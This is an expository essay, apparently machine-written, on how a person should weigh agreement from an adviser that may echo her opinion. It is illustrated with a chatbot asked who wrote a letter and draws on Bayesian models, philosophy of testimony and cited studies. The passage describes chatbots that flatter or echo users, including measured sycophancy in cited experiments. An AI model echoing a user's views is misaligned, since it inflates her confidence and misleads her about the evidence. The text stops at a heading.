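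Combining conversations can create a false alarm, so the comparison has to hold her credence fixed. Suppose the owner investigates many letters with an impartial adviser. She has a credence of 0.8 about half of them and 0.2 about the rest, and the politician did write 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. She will say "he wrote it" mostly about the first group, where matches are more common. Across all the letters, she will hear of a match about 54 percent of the time after that statement and 46 percent of the time after the opposite one, even though the adviser isn't echoing her.

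The test can also miss an echo. Suppose the chatbot treats the first opinion she states as true for the rest of the conversation. A real chatbot might easily do this, since it can usually see the earlier messages. Even if she later expresses doubt, it will keep reporting matches 60 percent of the time, just as an honest adviser would if the politician had written the letter.

Replies can also vary for an innocent reason. In the model, she picks her statement at random, but a real person usually says "I'm starting to think he didn't write it" because something has changed her mind. If she mentions that the handwriting looks wrong, an honest adviser should respond to that. To rule this out, someone has to vary the stated opinion deliberately and keep everything else the same.

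### Comparing people who asked the same question

Suppose 100 people start with a credence of 0.6 that the politician wrote this letter, and each talks to a matched echo. About 60 will become certain that he wrote it, and about 40 that he didn't. The group's average credence stays at 0.6 throughout, while every member becomes more certain. *A Rational Analysis* notes that the population makes no progress, though it doesn't propose this as a test.

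With honest evidence, nearly all of them should end up on the same side. A classic 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considers two people who start with different opinions and see the same endless stream of data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that their forecasts of everything still to come will eventually agree, provided that neither has ruled out something the other considers possible. If there are finitely many hypotheses, such as that the politician wrote the letter or that he didn't, and each person gives the true one some credence, both sets of forecasts also approach the truth.

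People don't need to start with similar credences. Suppose one person starts at 0.1 and another at 0.9, and both see 36 matches and 24 mismatches, the average result of 60 comparisons if the politician wrote the letter. Their credences rise to 0.94 and 0.999. They don't need to see the same comparisons either, as long as each sees enough honest ones about the same letter.

Comparing where separate conversations end up can be a powerful test. Suppose four people start at 0.6 and each talk to the chatbot separately until they are 99 percent sure one way or the other. The chance that they don't all end up on the same side is less than 5 percent with an impartial bot and about 84 percent with the matched echo. The test would take more than 200 rounds in total, but nobody would have to keep changing their stance. Ghosh and colleagues' proposal to start several fresh conversations with one chatbot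 relies on the same idea.

But agreement doesn't prove that people learned anything. If all four had started at 0.95, a matched echo would have left them in agreement about 81 percent of the time. They would also agree if the chatbot pushed everyone toward the same answer, whatever they believed at first.

Disagreement doesn't prove an echo either. Some people may have ruled out the truth in advance. In one of QuantEcon's examples, one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and another is certain that it does so 75 percent of the time, so no number of tosses will reconcile them. Agreement can also be slow. In another example, a sceptic who at first expects heads 11 percent of the time and an optimist who expects it 89 percent of the time watch the same 600 tosses. By the end, their forecasts of the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities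 for some longer-run events still differ by 23 points.

Honest learners may also disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose the owner and her brother see the same long series of spelling comparisons, 60 percent of which match, and both expect about the same rate in future comparisons. She thinks that rate is typical of the politician, while he thinks any educated writer of the period would have matched as often. More comparisons won't settle this. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about what the evidence means can be enough for lasting disagreement, with each person almost sure that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

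How often this happens depends on the kind of uncertainty. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main example, agreement breaks down if the probability people give to surprising match rates falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but holds if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. They also show that if the uncertainty is small enough, people's beliefs move close together and stay close for a long time before separating again. So comparing people may work better after a moderately long conversation than after an extremely long one.

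Other results also suggest that rationality doesn't require convergence. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) conclude in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that ideally rational people can polarize even with an infinite stream of shared evidence. *Bayesian Polarization* rules out lasting polarization under one definition, but it also identifies public information that can keep people polarized on several issues at once.

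An observer can often tell these cases apart by comparing the replies as well as the conclusions. The owner and her brother disagree about the same replies, which match 60 percent of the time. Two people who have spiralled in opposite directions would have received different replies about the same letter, with matches about 60 percent of the time for one and 40 percent for the other.

### When the signs point in different directions

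A chatbot can echo people noticeably and still bring them together. Suppose the politician wrote the letter, and a user has become almost certain that he didn't. If a share e of the replies are matched echoes and the rest are honest, she hears of a match with probability

0.6 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × e = 0.6 − 0.2e

This is more than half whenever e is less than half, so the replies still tend to move her back toward the truth. At e = 0.4, what she says changes the chance of hearing about a match by eight percentage points, yet everyone who keeps talking should eventually end up on the right side. When e is above one half, some people will get stuck on the wrong side. The exact threshold depends on this model, but it shows that the two comparisons can disagree because comparing replies tests for any echo, whereas comparing people tests whether there is enough honest information to overcome it.

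Conlon and Schwardmann measured both in the same experiment. The ordinary chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning. Participants' own arguments might explain some of that gap, but it was still 23.4 points in the chatbot's first replies to standard messages that differed only in the stated leaning. So the replies depended on the user's opinion, even though the chats brought opposite-leaning people closer together. With the more sycophantic version, the 28.7-point gap grew to 58.7 points and the convergence almost disappeared.

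That is roughly what a mixture of echo and information would produce. People also converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts, and on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people's decisions 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. The other tasks, such as deciding how much money to give to a stranger, have no correct answer. People may have converged on those because they learned something, or because the chatbot nudged them all toward its usual advice.

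## How much is agreement worth from an adviser who has heard your opinion?

Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot both informed people and echoed their opinions, so its agreement is some evidence that a user is right, but weaker evidence than it appears. How much it should raise her confidence depends on how much more often the chatbot agrees with people who are right than with people who are wrong.

### The guru and his followers

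A version of this problem arises when a novice finds that two experts disagree and one has far more supporters. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that the novice shouldn't automatically side with the majority. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing one follower, or a thousand, repeat it, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

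His proof uses Bayes' rule. Suppose X believes a claim and Y agrees. The likelihood ratio of the two opinions together is the ratio for X's opinion multiplied by

probability that Y agrees with X if X is right ÷ probability that Y agrees with X if X is wrong

A blind follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so this second ratio is 1 and only X's opinion counts. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees less often but at the same rate in both cases, such as 80 percent of the time when X is right and 80 percent when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

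In a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, the user plays the role of the guru. The letter's owner has already accounted for whatever made her suspect the politician, so she should multiply her odds only by the second ratio. The matched echo is also a non-discriminating reflector, since it contradicts her equally often whether she is right or wrong.

An adviser can hear the owner's opinion first and still agree for good reasons. Goldman describes someone who listens to X's argument, thinks of objections that X never considered, and agrees only after answering them. If X had been wrong, one of those objections might have succeeded. A chatbot's agreement could support the owner's theory in the same way if the chatbot really tried to refute the theory and would have told her if it had succeeded.

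### When copied opinions count

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of trusting a view more when more people hold it. In his main example, as Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate, people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad at forecasting but good at judging meteorologists. If so, their trust in her is a reason to trust her more. Alexandra's (2014) review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now* finds the argument persuasive.

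To see how much such a follower could add, suppose half of all archivists are right 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time. An archivist picked at random is right 70 percent of the time, so his opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Now suppose a colleague never looks at the letter, but endorses 80 percent of what the good archivists say and 20 percent of what the poor ones say. The chance that the archivist supports a claim and the colleague endorses him is 0.41 if the claim is true and 0.09 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for the two together is about 4.6, so the endorsement nearly doubles the odds that the claim is true.

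But this colleague isn't a non-discriminating reflector by Goldman's definition, because he endorses the archivist about 59 percent of the time when the archivist is right and 30 percent when the archivist is wrong. So the example seems to show that copying can be informative, which Goldman's equation already allows. For a chatbot to help in this way, it would have to endorse reliable users' hunches more often than unreliable users'. If it calls everyone perceptive, its praise is no evidence that the owner is perceptive.

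Coady defends rumours on similar grounds. People tend to pass on only what they find plausible, so a widespread rumour has passed many people's judgment. Alexandra objects that members of a group with shared false beliefs will find the same falsehoods plausible. He accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, but points out that workers care whether these rumours are true, that some of them have relevant information, and that they know whose word to trust. The owner's theory gets no comparable check when an agreeable chatbot repeats it back.

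Jennifer Lackey made a different objection in 2013, which *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) explains using a logic exam. You don't know an answer, so you look at the papers of three equally good students. Beth and Chad gave the same answer and Anna gave a different one, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's answer is still some additional evidence if he checked Beth's, or at least considered whether she was reliable. If he copied blindly, he was irrational, so he isn't really Anna and Beth's equal. We can then dismiss his answer without any special principle about dependence.

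Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody has to copy. Millions of people can tell the sex of a chicken by how it struts, and a woman called Dawn can tell by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say that a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, the chicken is about equally likely to be either. The millions count as one person because anyone who knew one person's conclusion could have predicted the rest.

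### Could she have predicted that it would agree?

Barnett defines one opinion as completely dependent on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. If Chad always checks Beth's answers but never changes them, his agreement adds nothing. Suppose instead that he has a 50 percent chance of catching each mistake and never changes a correct answer. He then agrees every time she is right and half the time she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right.

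An unpredictable opinion can also be worthless. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, when he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer can learn from his only whether he rolled a six.

The same idea leads to a simple limit, which the letter's owner can calculate without knowing who wrote the letter. By Bayes' rule, her credence after the chatbot agrees is the probability that she is right and it agrees, divided by the probability that it agrees. The first of these can't be more than the probability that she is right. So

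credence after agreement ≤ credence before ÷ probability of agreement

If her credence was 0.6 and she was 95 percent sure the chatbot would agree, its agreement can raise her credence to 0.63 at most. The limit also applies to a whole conversation. If she thought at the start that the chatbot had a 70 percent chance of supporting her theory throughout, that support can raise her credence from 0.6 to 0.86 at most. She would need to write down her prediction beforehand, since people find it easy to believe afterwards that they were surprised.

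### The arithmetic of a partial echo

Most chatbots presumably echo the user some of the time. Suppose an adviser is right 70 percent of the time when it answers honestly, but in a share s of its replies it agrees with the user whether or not she is right. It then agrees with probability s + 0.7(1 − s) if she is right and s + 0.3(1 − s) if she is wrong. The likelihood ratio of agreement is the first probability divided by the second.

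| Share of echoes (s) | Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Ratio for one agreement | Ratio for ten agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 4,800 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 65% | 1.31 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 93% | 1.04 | 1.5 |

The last column assumes that the ten replies are about ten separate pieces of evidence, and that each reply has an independent chance of being an echo. If she starts at a credence of 0.5 and the adviser echoes her 90 percent of the time, ten agreements should raise her credence to 0.60. If she assumes it never echoes her, they will raise it above 0.999.

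Disagreement keeps its full weight as evidence because an echo never disagrees, so an adviser that disagrees must be answering honestly. The ratio is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, whatever the value of s. At s = 0.9, it takes about 20 agreements to offset one disagreement. A user who weighs both equally, or who treats the rare disagreement as a glitch, gives disagreement too little weight relative to agreement.

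If the chatbot can choose among true facts, its disagreement deserves even more weight, because it disagrees only when it has found nothing that supports her view. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a contradiction from the fully sycophantic, factual bot has a likelihood ratio of 0.44 (0.16/0.36), compared with 0.67 from an impartial bot. Agreement has a ratio of 1.31 from the sycophantic bot, compared with 1.5 from the impartial one.

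Suppose instead that the chatbot either echoes her for the whole conversation or is honest throughout, with a 50 percent chance of each. One agreement then has a ratio of 1.31, as before, and two have a ratio of 1.37. But ten have a ratio of only 1.03, because such a long run of agreement makes it very likely that the chatbot is echoing her. If it agrees nine times and disagrees once, it can't be echoing her, so all nine agreements count in full. The ratio for the ten replies is then about 880, so the single contradiction should make her much more confident in her theory.

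Real chatbots probably fall between these two cases. They may echo more on some topics than others, and an occasional disagreement doesn't prove that the rest of the conversation was honest. She would also have to estimate s and the adviser's accuracy, which is hard when nobody can check its answers.

### Many reports from one origin

The chatbot can repeat other people's opinions as well as the owner's. For example, several of the reports it cites may draw on the same biography. Treating such reports as independent evidence is called double counting.

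Often the reports overlap only partly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for estimates whose errors are normally distributed and equally large on average. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then k estimates are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. When the errors are independent, averaging k estimates divides the variance by k, but shared errors don't cancel out.

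Suppose ten dealers estimate what the letter would fetch at auction, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they all consulted the same sales records. Their estimates are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred such estimates would be equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than 2. In general, the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

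Enke and Zimmermann's experiments in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) found that many people count the same information twice when it reaches them through overlapping sources, so their beliefs respond too strongly to retold stories. On a scale where 0 means allowing correctly for the overlap and 1 means treating the signals as independent, the median was 0.68 among the 47 people who received correlated signals and 0.05 among those who received uncorrelated ones. The median was still 0.65 when higher stakes roughly doubled average earnings, but it was zero in a simpler version of the task.

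So people can correct for overlap, at least when the problem is simple enough. A conversation of forty messages is not that simple, because the owner would have to remember which reasons were her own, which came from the chatbot, and which were her own reasons reworded by the chatbot.

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models a whole group making this mistake of failing to allow for repetition, which it calls persuasion bias. In the model, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are, because others hear a well-connected person's opinion again through other people. A popular chatbot is very well connected, so if the owner's friends have all asked it about the letter, she may be hearing the chatbot's opinion again when they agree.

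### Teaching models to recognise a copy

Chatbots can also count the same evidence twice. The owner might tell the chatbot that the spelling matches, receive a summary that mentions the match, and quote the summary in her next message. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training can stop a model from counting such repetitions as new evidence. The method relies on provenance, a record of the original observation behind each report.

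They built short problems in which several reports bear on a yes-or-no question. Some reports describe new observations and others pass on earlier ones, and the prompt states which is which. The correct answer depends only on the distinct observations. Suppose all we know about a source's reliability is that it has been right seven times and wrong three times. Under their model, its first observation doubles the odds of the answer it supports, and repeating that observation leaves the odds unchanged. A second, separate observation from the source with the same result multiplies the odds by 1.8 rather than 2, because both observations are less trustworthy if the source is unreliable.

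The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, in two ways. The ordinary training gave them correct probabilities for individual problems. The new method also penalised them for changing their answer after a repetition, or for letting the amount of earlier repetition change how they responded to the same new observation. The researchers then tested the models with chains of eight reports that quoted the model's own previous answer and added no evidence. On average, the models' odds shifted by a factor of about three after ordinary training and by about 10 percent after the new method.

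A model could achieve this by ignoring everything, so the researchers also compared pairs of reports with the same author and result, one a copy and the other a new measurement. The ordinarily trained models distinguished between them only 3 to 7 percent as much as they should have. The new method raised this to 77–78 percent.

Huang and colleagues also simulated users who repeated the model's view back to it more often when the model sounded more confident. The new training reduced the resulting drift and errors by 65 to 91 percent. But the prompts in the simulation always stated correctly where each report came from. A real user who writes "I've read that this spelling was unusual" may have forgotten that she read it in the chatbot's previous answer.

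### When counting each source once makes things worse

A simpler remedy is to tell the chatbot to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this in October 2026 and found that it can do harm. In their problems, two sources each give three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65 percent of the time. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source and told the models what it was. This let the researchers calculate the right answer exactly and measure a model's error by its squared distance from that answer.

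Each model answered the same problems with and without an extra instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The table shows how much worse following this rule makes an otherwise perfect reasoner, and how it affects Claude Haiku 5.5, which tended to double count.

| Correlation within a source | Independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | Error added for a perfect reasoner | Change in Haiku's error |
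|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.045 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.024 | +0.007 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.012 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.030 |

At a correlation of 1, the later reports are copies of the first, so ignoring them loses no information. At zero, the reports share a source but not their errors, as when three archivists at one library examine the letter separately. Ignoring two of those reports discards most of the evidence.

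Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave almost exactly the right answers without the instruction. They also followed the instruction almost exactly, which made their answers worse whenever the correlation was below 1. The weaker GPT-6 Luna relied too much on the starting probability. At zero correlation, the instruction reduced its error by 0.014, even though Luna mostly failed to follow it. How closely a model follows the instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction helps.

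The researchers also tried a more careful note, which explained that copies add nothing but separate reports from one source may add something. It never increased the error of any of these four models by more than 0.0002. But this experiment gave exact figures for how strongly the reports depended on each other. When a later exploratory run replaced those figures with a verbal description, Opus matched the exact answer in only 32 percent of problems and Sol in 44 percent, down from 100 percent for both.

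The letter's owner is right to count her own reasons only once when the chatbot merely rewords them. That rule is too strict for an archivist who read the biography and then checked its claim against a parish register.

### What does a second chatbot add?

Agreement from a second chatbot is weaker evidence if the two chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 70 percent of the time and neither has heard the owner's opinion. If their errors are independent, the second chatbot's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2.33, the same as the first's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the second's ratio falls to 1.55, and at 0.5 it is 1.31.

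That last figure is the same as for an adviser that echoes half the time because the formulas are the same, with ρ in place of s. If the first chatbot is right, the second is right with probability ρ + 0.7(1 − ρ). If the first is wrong, the second makes the same mistake with probability ρ + 0.3(1 − ρ). When two chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second one's agreement is therefore worth as much as if it copied the first one's answer half the time, even if the two have never had any contact. Barnett's chicken experts may likewise have discovered the same method separately.

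Researchers can measure this correlation directly only on questions with known answers, because they have to know which replies are wrong. It could easily be higher for an obscure politician than for ordinary factual questions, since both chatbots may have learned about him from the same few texts. Asking the same chatbot again in a new conversation would presumably add even less evidence, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

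Shared mistakes can be a clue that two sources aren't independent. Shao and colleagues mention methods that use sources' reports to estimate how much the sources depend on each other. If both chatbots give the same wrong birth date for the politician, they probably got it from the same place, because there are many wrong dates they could have given. The owner can use this test even if she can't check who wrote the letter, because she can check the birth date.

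What she tells the second chatbot may matter more than which one she picks. If she tells both chatbots whom she suspects, and each echoes her 90 percent of the time, their joint agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09, even if their errors are independent when they aren't echoing her. If she doesn't tell the second chatbot her opinion and its errors are independent of the first's, its support is worth about as much as 20 agreements from an adviser that echoes her 90 percent of the time. Pasting in the first chatbot's summary would lose much of this advantage, because the second could then echo the first.

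### Counting origins instead of reports

These results suggest that the owner can check her own transcript for double counting. Her confidence should grow with the number of distinct origins behind the chatbot's replies. If it grows with the number of replies instead, she is probably counting some evidence more than once.

To check, she can go through the conversation and note where each reason first appeared and what observation it rests on. Suppose she finds thirty statements in favour of her theory that rest on only five observations, three of which she supplied herself. Her starting credence of 0.5 already took those three into account. If each of the two new observations has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her credence should now be about 0.69. To reach 0.95, she would need at least eight new observations of that strength in total, or two much stronger ones.

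She can also check whether her confidence rose during stretches of the conversation where nothing new appeared. If it did, she should be able to explain why. A restatement can justify the increase by clearing up a misunderstanding or bringing out a consequence she had missed, and a partly independent report deserves some weight. But if she can only say that the case now sounds stronger, the repetition has probably persuaded her.

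Counting origins won't protect her from a chatbot that mentions only the spellings that match, since its reports could all be true and all have different origins. To detect this selective reporting, she would have to ask how many spellings it compared.

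## Can you learn how reliable an adviser is without checking its answers?

To weigh the chatbot's agreement, the owner of the letter needs to know how often the chatbot is right. Some sources are easy to check. The makers of a pregnancy test, for example, can try it on many women, wait to see who is pregnant, and count the errors. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) calls this an outcome-based strategy. The owner can't use it because she will never learn who wrote the letter. But she can trust the chatbot more when it says something she already finds plausible, and less when it says something she doubts. The paper calls this belief-based updating, since her own beliefs take the place of the missing outcomes.

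### How one report changes both trust and belief

In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple Bayesian model of this strategy. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which says yes with probability a whatever the truth is. Let h be the owner's credence that the politician wrote the letter, and r her credence that the chatbot is reliable. The probability that it says he wrote the letter is then

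r + (1 − r)a if he did

(1 − r)a if he didn't

If it does say so, Bayes' rule changes both of her credences:

new h = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

new r = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

The table shows the results if she starts with r = 0.5 and thinks a randomiser would say yes half the time.

| Her credence before | Her credence after a yes | Her trust in the chatbot after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
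| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Her trust rises whenever h is greater than a, that is, when she finds the claim more probable than a randomiser's yes. This is reasonable for a single report. If a stranger tells you that the earth is flat, you should probably think less of the stranger. But over several reports, trust and belief can reinforce each other. A plausible report raises her trust, and a trusted report raises her belief, which makes the next report of the same kind seem more plausible. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) finds something similar in a more general model, in which a Bayesian who doubts the stated information shows a form of confirmation bias.

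How much this circle raises her credence depends on how she does the calculation. Suppose she starts at h = 0.6 and hears two yeses. If she considers them together, her credence should rise to 0.88. The second yes adds less than the first because both are worthless if the chatbot is a randomiser. If she instead updates after the first yes and then treats her new h and r as a fresh starting point, forgetting how she arrived at them, her credence rises to 0.94. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, consider this shortcut largely unavoidable in practice. To avoid it, people would have to remember every report and redo the whole calculation each time.

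Even the correct calculation assumes that an unreliable source answers at random and so will sooner or later contradict itself, which is why a source that keeps giving the same answer earns trust. This assumption fails for an echo, which is as consistent as the person it echoes. If the owner thought that an unreliable chatbot would always say yes to her, she would set a to 1. The first yes would then raise her credence from 0.6 to 0.75 and lower her trust from 0.5 to 0.375, and further yeses would change nothing. Chandra and colleagues' informed user is protected in a similar way because she considers the possibility that the chatbot is sycophantic.

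### When a denial counts as support

Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows a source to have any accuracy from 0 to 1, so it includes sources that are usually wrong. A person hearing from the source spreads her credence over these possible accuracies, and M is the average accuracy she expects. When the source reports a claim, she multiplies her odds for that claim by M/(1 − M). If M is below one half, she treats the report as evidence against the claim.

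Suppose the owner is 95 percent sure of her theory, and an archivist keeps telling her that she is wrong. She starts with the same distribution over his reliability as in most of the simulations below, so at first she expects him to be right two thirds of the time. The table compares the step-by-step shortcut with a calculation that considers all his denials together.

| Denials heard | Her credence, step by step | Her credence, all together |
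|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.919 | 0.826 |

With the shortcut, two denials reduce her trust in the archivist to 0.43, so the third makes her more confident in her theory. This never happens in the full calculation, where n denials multiply the odds against her theory by n + 1. The denials are a reason to distrust the archivist only if her theory is true, since he has been right every time if it is false. The shortcut goes wrong because she keeps the lower trust but ignores that condition when she hears the next denial.

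Merdes and colleagues tested step-by-step versions of both models on simulated people who each received ten reports from one source. They compared these with simulated people who always assumed the source was right 66 percent of the time. Adjusting trust made almost no difference to accuracy. The people who adjusted their trust also failed to detect a source that always lied, even in Olsson's model, which allows for liars. A consistent liar and a consistent truth-teller each repeat one answer ten times, and people who start with some trust will take either for a truth-teller.

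The simulated people did better at judging the source when they knew how often claims of that kind were true. If 95 percent are true, a source that denies most of them is probably unreliable. But this knowledge came from outside the source's reports, and the gains in accuracy were still limited. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can establish a source's reliability from its reports alone.

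### Groups that split into factions

In a group, people who judge sources by agreement can lose the ability to correct one another. Hahn and colleagues simulated networks of 30 to 90 people trying to find out whether a single claim was true. Each person occasionally received evidence from the world that was right 55, 66 or 75 percent of the time, and those who were more than 80 percent sure sometimes told their neighbours what they believed. Each person also had a double who saw the same evidence from the world but talked to nobody.

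The researchers called a group polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9 percent sure of the claim and another was equally sure of the opposite. This never happened among doubles whose trust was fixed. It happened in some groups whose members either adjusted their trust without talking or talked without adjusting their trust. It was most common when members did both, and larger networks made it worse. The people in these networks also treated their neighbours' opinions as independent, so double counting presumably contributed.

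Adjusting trust can help at first. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) simulates networks of people judging a claim that is always true. When evidence was right 66 percent of the time, networks that adjusted their trust were closest to the truth on average after about 20 steps. Networks with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the adjusting networks had split into lasting camps that could discount each other's reports or even treat them as support for their own view. The paper argues that isolated people with fixed trust would eventually do best of all, but the simulation did not run long enough to show this.

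Sharing data instead of opinions doesn't prevent this. In O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, the simulated people are like doctors choosing between a treatment that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better. They share their results honestly but discount results from colleagues who disagree with them. In the simplest version, a doctor's credence that a reported result really occurred is

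1 − d × m × (1 − p)

where p is how probable she thought the result was beforehand, d is the difference between the two doctors' credences, and m is the strength of her mistrust. When d × m reaches 1, this equals p, so the report has no effect on her. If m is 2, for example, she ignores anyone whose credence differs from hers by 0.5. In one version of the model, she treats reports from people still further away as evidence for the opposite. Doctors who wrongly prefer the old treatment stop trying the new one, so they can learn about it only from the colleagues they have stopped believing.

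Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extended the model to two unrelated questions, with members' trust in each other depending on their agreement about both. In some groups, half the members started out certain of one answer to the first question and half certain of the other. When these groups also polarised on the second question, they tended to split along the same lines. As mistrust increased, the share of members with false beliefs in polarised groups approached one half.

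The owner and her chatbot could form a faction of two. If she judges advisers by whether they agree with her about the letter, she will trust a sycophantic chatbot more than an honest archivist, and she may then prefer its opinion on other questions too. People seem to judge sources roughly this way. Merdes and colleagues cite evidence from simple scenarios in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), and an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also supports Bovens and Hartmann's model. The simulations show what this habit can do under particular assumptions, but they don't measure how much real polarisation it causes.

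### The gas gauge and the jester

Philosophers call a blatant form of this circle bootstrapping. In an example from Jonathan Vogel in 2000, a driver called Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's gas gauge works. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and then notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, because it has never been wrong. But she has only compared the gauge with itself. In the same way, the owner might recall forty replies that all seemed correct, when the chatbot's own arguments persuaded her that they were.

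Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. If the gauge works, this view implies that each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank is justified, and her conclusion about the gauge seems to follow. According to Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem arises for any theory that lets a source justify a belief before the person has reason to think the source reliable.

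Titelbaum thinks the problem is that Roxanne is conducting a "no-lose investigation". She starts without justification for believing that the gauge is reliable, and she knows in advance that her readings will never count against its reliability. She also knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so. Titelbaum argues that an investigation that can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either, except in a few special cases, such as those involving memory loss.

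He also imagines a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester has had many, and every story he tells is true. Even so, the king learns nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard equally convincing stories if it were false. An owner gives an obliging chatbot much the same order when she tells it whom she suspects and asks for reasons that support her suspicion.

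Philosophers disagree about how much of this reasoning to forbid. Part of our justification for trusting our eyes comes from things we have seen, so a ban on all circular support might leave us unable to trust anything. Titelbaum cites James Van Cleve's argument that any theory that avoids bootstrapping will be vulnerable to scepticism. Douven and Kelp argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that fairly modest restrictions are enough and that a complete ban would be a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* finds no completely satisfactory solution.

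With an instrument like the gauge, Roxanne doesn't need to settle the general question, because she can check the tank with a dipstick. The dipstick may be no more accurate than the gauge, but its reading doesn't depend on the gauge's.

### What three sources can reveal

If several sources answer the same questions independently, their pattern of agreement can reveal how accurate each one is, even if nobody ever learns the correct answers. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published such a method for estimating clinicians' error rates when patients' true conditions are unknown.

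Suppose the owner, the chatbot and an archivist each judge a large collection of unsigned letters. The politician wrote half of them, and each judge is equally accurate on the letters he wrote and the ones he didn't. Write a judge's accuracy as (1 + a)/2, so that a is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If we score each correct answer as +1 and each mistake as −1, the judge's average score is

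(1 + a)/2 − (1 − a)/2 = a

Two judges agree about a letter when they are both right or both wrong, so the product of their scores is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. We can calculate this product without knowing who wrote the letter. If their errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of their average scores, a₁a₂.

With two judges, that gives one equation with two unknowns. Suppose the owner and the chatbot agree about 68 percent of the letters, which makes the average product 0.36. They could each be 80 percent accurate, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Or one could be perfect and the other 68 percent accurate. You can't tell from their answers alone which of these possibilities is true.

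A third judge provides two more equations and only one more unknown. Suppose the owner and the chatbot are each 80 percent accurate and the archivist is 70 percent accurate, so that a₁ = a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4. The average products are 0.36 for the owner and the chatbot, and 0.24 for each of them with the archivist. We can then recover the owner's accuracy from the products alone:

a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃) = 0.36 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.36

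So a₁ is 0.6, and the owner is 80 percent accurate. The same calculation for the archivist gives a₃² = 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.36 = 0.16, so he is 70 percent accurate.

Two sources can sometimes be enough. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two diagnostic tests by giving both tests to two groups of patients with different rates of the disease. The method requires the tests to make independent errors and be equally accurate in both groups.

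The three-source method can't rule out that the judges were right only 20, 20 and 30 percent of the time. Those accuracies would produce the same agreement rates, because reversing the sign of every a leaves the products unchanged. This is the consistent liar problem again, and to rule it out we have to assume that at least one judge does better than chance. The method also needs more data than checking answers directly. With 400 letters, its estimate of the owner's accuracy would have a standard error of about four percentage points. Checking her answers would give the same precision with 100 letters.

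### How an echo discredits the outsider

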